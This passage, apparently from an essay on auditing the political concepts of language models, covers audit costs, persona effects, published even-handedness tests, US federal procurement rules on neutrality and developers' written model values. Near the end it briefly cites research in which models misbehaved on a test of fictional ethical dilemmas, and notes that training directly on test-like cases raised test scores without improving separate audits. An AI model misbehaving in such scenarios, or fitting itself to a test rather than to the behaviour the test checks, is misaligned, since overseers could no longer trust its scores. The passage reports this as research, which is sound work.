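Each condition would need 1,440 prompts: 160 cases, 40 default verdicts, 640 verdicts under stipulated readings and their controls, 320 with changed facts, and 280 conflicts. For 60 conditions, that makes 86,400 replies per model. Bućan and colleagues collected 63,700 answers in two days, so software can handle this volume easily. The human work would be the larger burden. An analyst who checked 2% of the replies at three minutes each would need about 86 hours per model, in addition to writing the cases. A company that only wants to know whether an update has shifted its model to the left would do better with a questionnaire.

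The analysts' choices would still influence the result. The analysts could publish their cases and the concepts they rejected, then redo the predictions leaving out one analyst's contributions at a time. This would show readers whether, for example, the audit worked only with the socialist's cases.

Using models to judge the replies would save time, but their judgments would depend on how they interpret contested words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which different models applied incompatible definitions of hate speech when moderating content. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar problem with GPT-5, which sometimes rated a pair of replies "even-handed" although one of them, while helpful and neutral in tone, didn't do what the user had asked.

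Most of the audit avoids this problem because the model answers yes, no or "it depends". When the model gives written reasons, the auditors could ask the judge a narrow question, such as whether a reply mentions that the assistant can't afford to lose his job, rather than whether it expresses support for liberty. The analysts would then interpret the results.

### Role-play and the possibility of several structures

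The audit might describe the role a model is playing rather than the model itself. In the experiment by Bućan and colleagues, the persona accounted for about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in scores on the scale from tradition to progress. The choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. But Bućan and colleagues also discuss work by Sakhawat and colleagues, which attributed more than 90% of the variance to the model.

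The two studies' results could both be true of the same models, because Bućan and colleagues changed the persona and kept the wording fixed, while Sakhawat and colleagues did the reverse. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 25 points across personas, 4 across models and 1 across wordings. In a study that varies personas and models, personas would account for 625/641 of the variance, or 98%. In a study that varies wordings and models, models would account for 16/17, or 94%. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for personas is high partly because they chose personas to cover the whole political range.

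The audit therefore has to name the persona it describes, normally the default assistant with a published system prompt. The default still matters because few users ask the model to play a hardline authoritarian. But a company that gives its chatbot a strong character should audit that character separately.

A model may also have no single structure. Its English answers might depend on one set of links and its Spanish answers on another, in which case the auditors should publish two networks. Or the arrows might change with every rewording, which would suggest that the model has no settled arrangement of these concepts, and the auditors must be willing to report that. If their procedure always produced a tidy network, even from a model that answered at random, the network would not be evidence of structure in the model.

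### Tests of political even-handedness

Developers already audit their models' politics, but mainly to check whether the models treat users with different views alike. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts, with five versions of each question. The versions on immigration ranged from a neutral question about the border's role to an angry claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 then graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

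Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Emotionally charged liberal prompts affected objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but this is partly because few questions are politically slanted. If one response in a hundred were political, nearly 1% of those could be biased under this estimate.

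Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair took opposing political sides but asked for the same kind of help, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 31% of its answers, close to Grok 4's 34%, so mentioning the other side is different from helping both sides equally.

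Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness ratings, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar evaluation. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed, roughly the average score of the six models, they would agree on 82% by chance. κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.56 for the models and 0.17 for the people. Anthropic doesn't make this calculation, and the human graders may have seen a different mix of answers. But agreement between models can't settle what counts as even-handed if people agree so little about it.

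These tests use open-ended requests that resemble real use more closely than the Political Compass Test does, and Anthropic has released its prompts and code. The tests wouldn't separate models A and B, however, because each could write equally good essays for both sides. Pairing opposing sides also misses differences within a side, such as the one between Elias and Margaret, who both supported Sunday closing.

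Auditors could also use the same pairs to check how the model defines key terms. When a model argues for and against rent control, it should let each side use its own idea of fairness. If both essays define fairness as meeting people's needs, the essay against rent control will seem weaker even if the two are equally long, polite and detailed.

### US procurement rules on neutrality

American government buyers also have to consider neutrality. An executive order of July 2025 set out two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required federal agencies to include both in new contracts for language models, except those for national security systems. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological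 judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies must at least ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report violations. They can also request the results of bias evaluations, and the memo gives testing pairs of political prompts as an example. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) covered the two principles in an acquisition letter in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

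The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs procurement for much of the government, has since moved away from the language of neutrality in its own contract clause. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the June draft no longer named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, but still defined the unbiased AI principles at length. Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that technology companies objected to those principles, among other parts of the clause.

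The final version mostly dropped them. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective on factual questions. They have seven days to tell the government about any change that materially increases bias. The government can also run automated assessments for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, the clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and the GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts in November, with formal rulemaking to follow.

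A structural audit couldn't certify that a model is neutral, because a model that applies a contested word has to favour some reading of it. But it could give a buyer more specific information. For example, an agency choosing a model to help assess requests for hardship relief may care less about its left–right score than about whether it treats a person with no savings as free to turn down a job. The budget office advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters, so for most commercial models only the developers could compare the network with the model's internal directions.

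### Written values as a reference

Some developers publish documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Analysts could map the concepts in such a document as they would those in a party programme, then compare the result with the model's own conceptual network. The document would give them a statement of the intended structure, which audits of models usually lack.

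The character traits that Anthropic has used to train Claude include two reasons for withholding political opinions. One is "my core value of allowing humans free choices", and the other is that offering opinions on sensitive topics isn't Claude's place. In most conversations, both reasons lead to the same behaviour. But if a user has read the arguments on both sides and wants Claude's opinion as one more thing to consider, respect for the user's free choice would seem to allow an answer, while a restriction on Claude's role wouldn't. Claude's behaviour in such cases would show which reason influences it more.

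A mismatch between the network and the document wouldn't always mean that training had failed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that these documents contain many deliberately ambiguous principles. Several analysts should therefore map the document first, and the auditors should count a mismatch only where the network departs from a link that the analysts agree on.

There is some evidence that the reasons in such documents affect behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it on documents about its constitution, or on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there, but not on separate audits.

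This is roughly what one would expect if reasons, unlike a list of correct verdicts, connect familiar cases to new ones. But Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour, not the arrangement of concepts. The advice may also have worked better because it covered a wider range of situations or taught the model what sort of character to be.

Developers could adapt the comparison to test the audit. They could train two copies of a model to give the same verdicts on a set of policies, one with reasons based on liberty and the other with reasons based on order, until both had the same compass score. These would be real versions of models A and B. The auditors, without knowing which copy was which, would draw a network for each and predict its answers to questions that set liberty against order. If their predictions were no better than predictions based on the compass score, the audit wouldn't be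 worth the effort.
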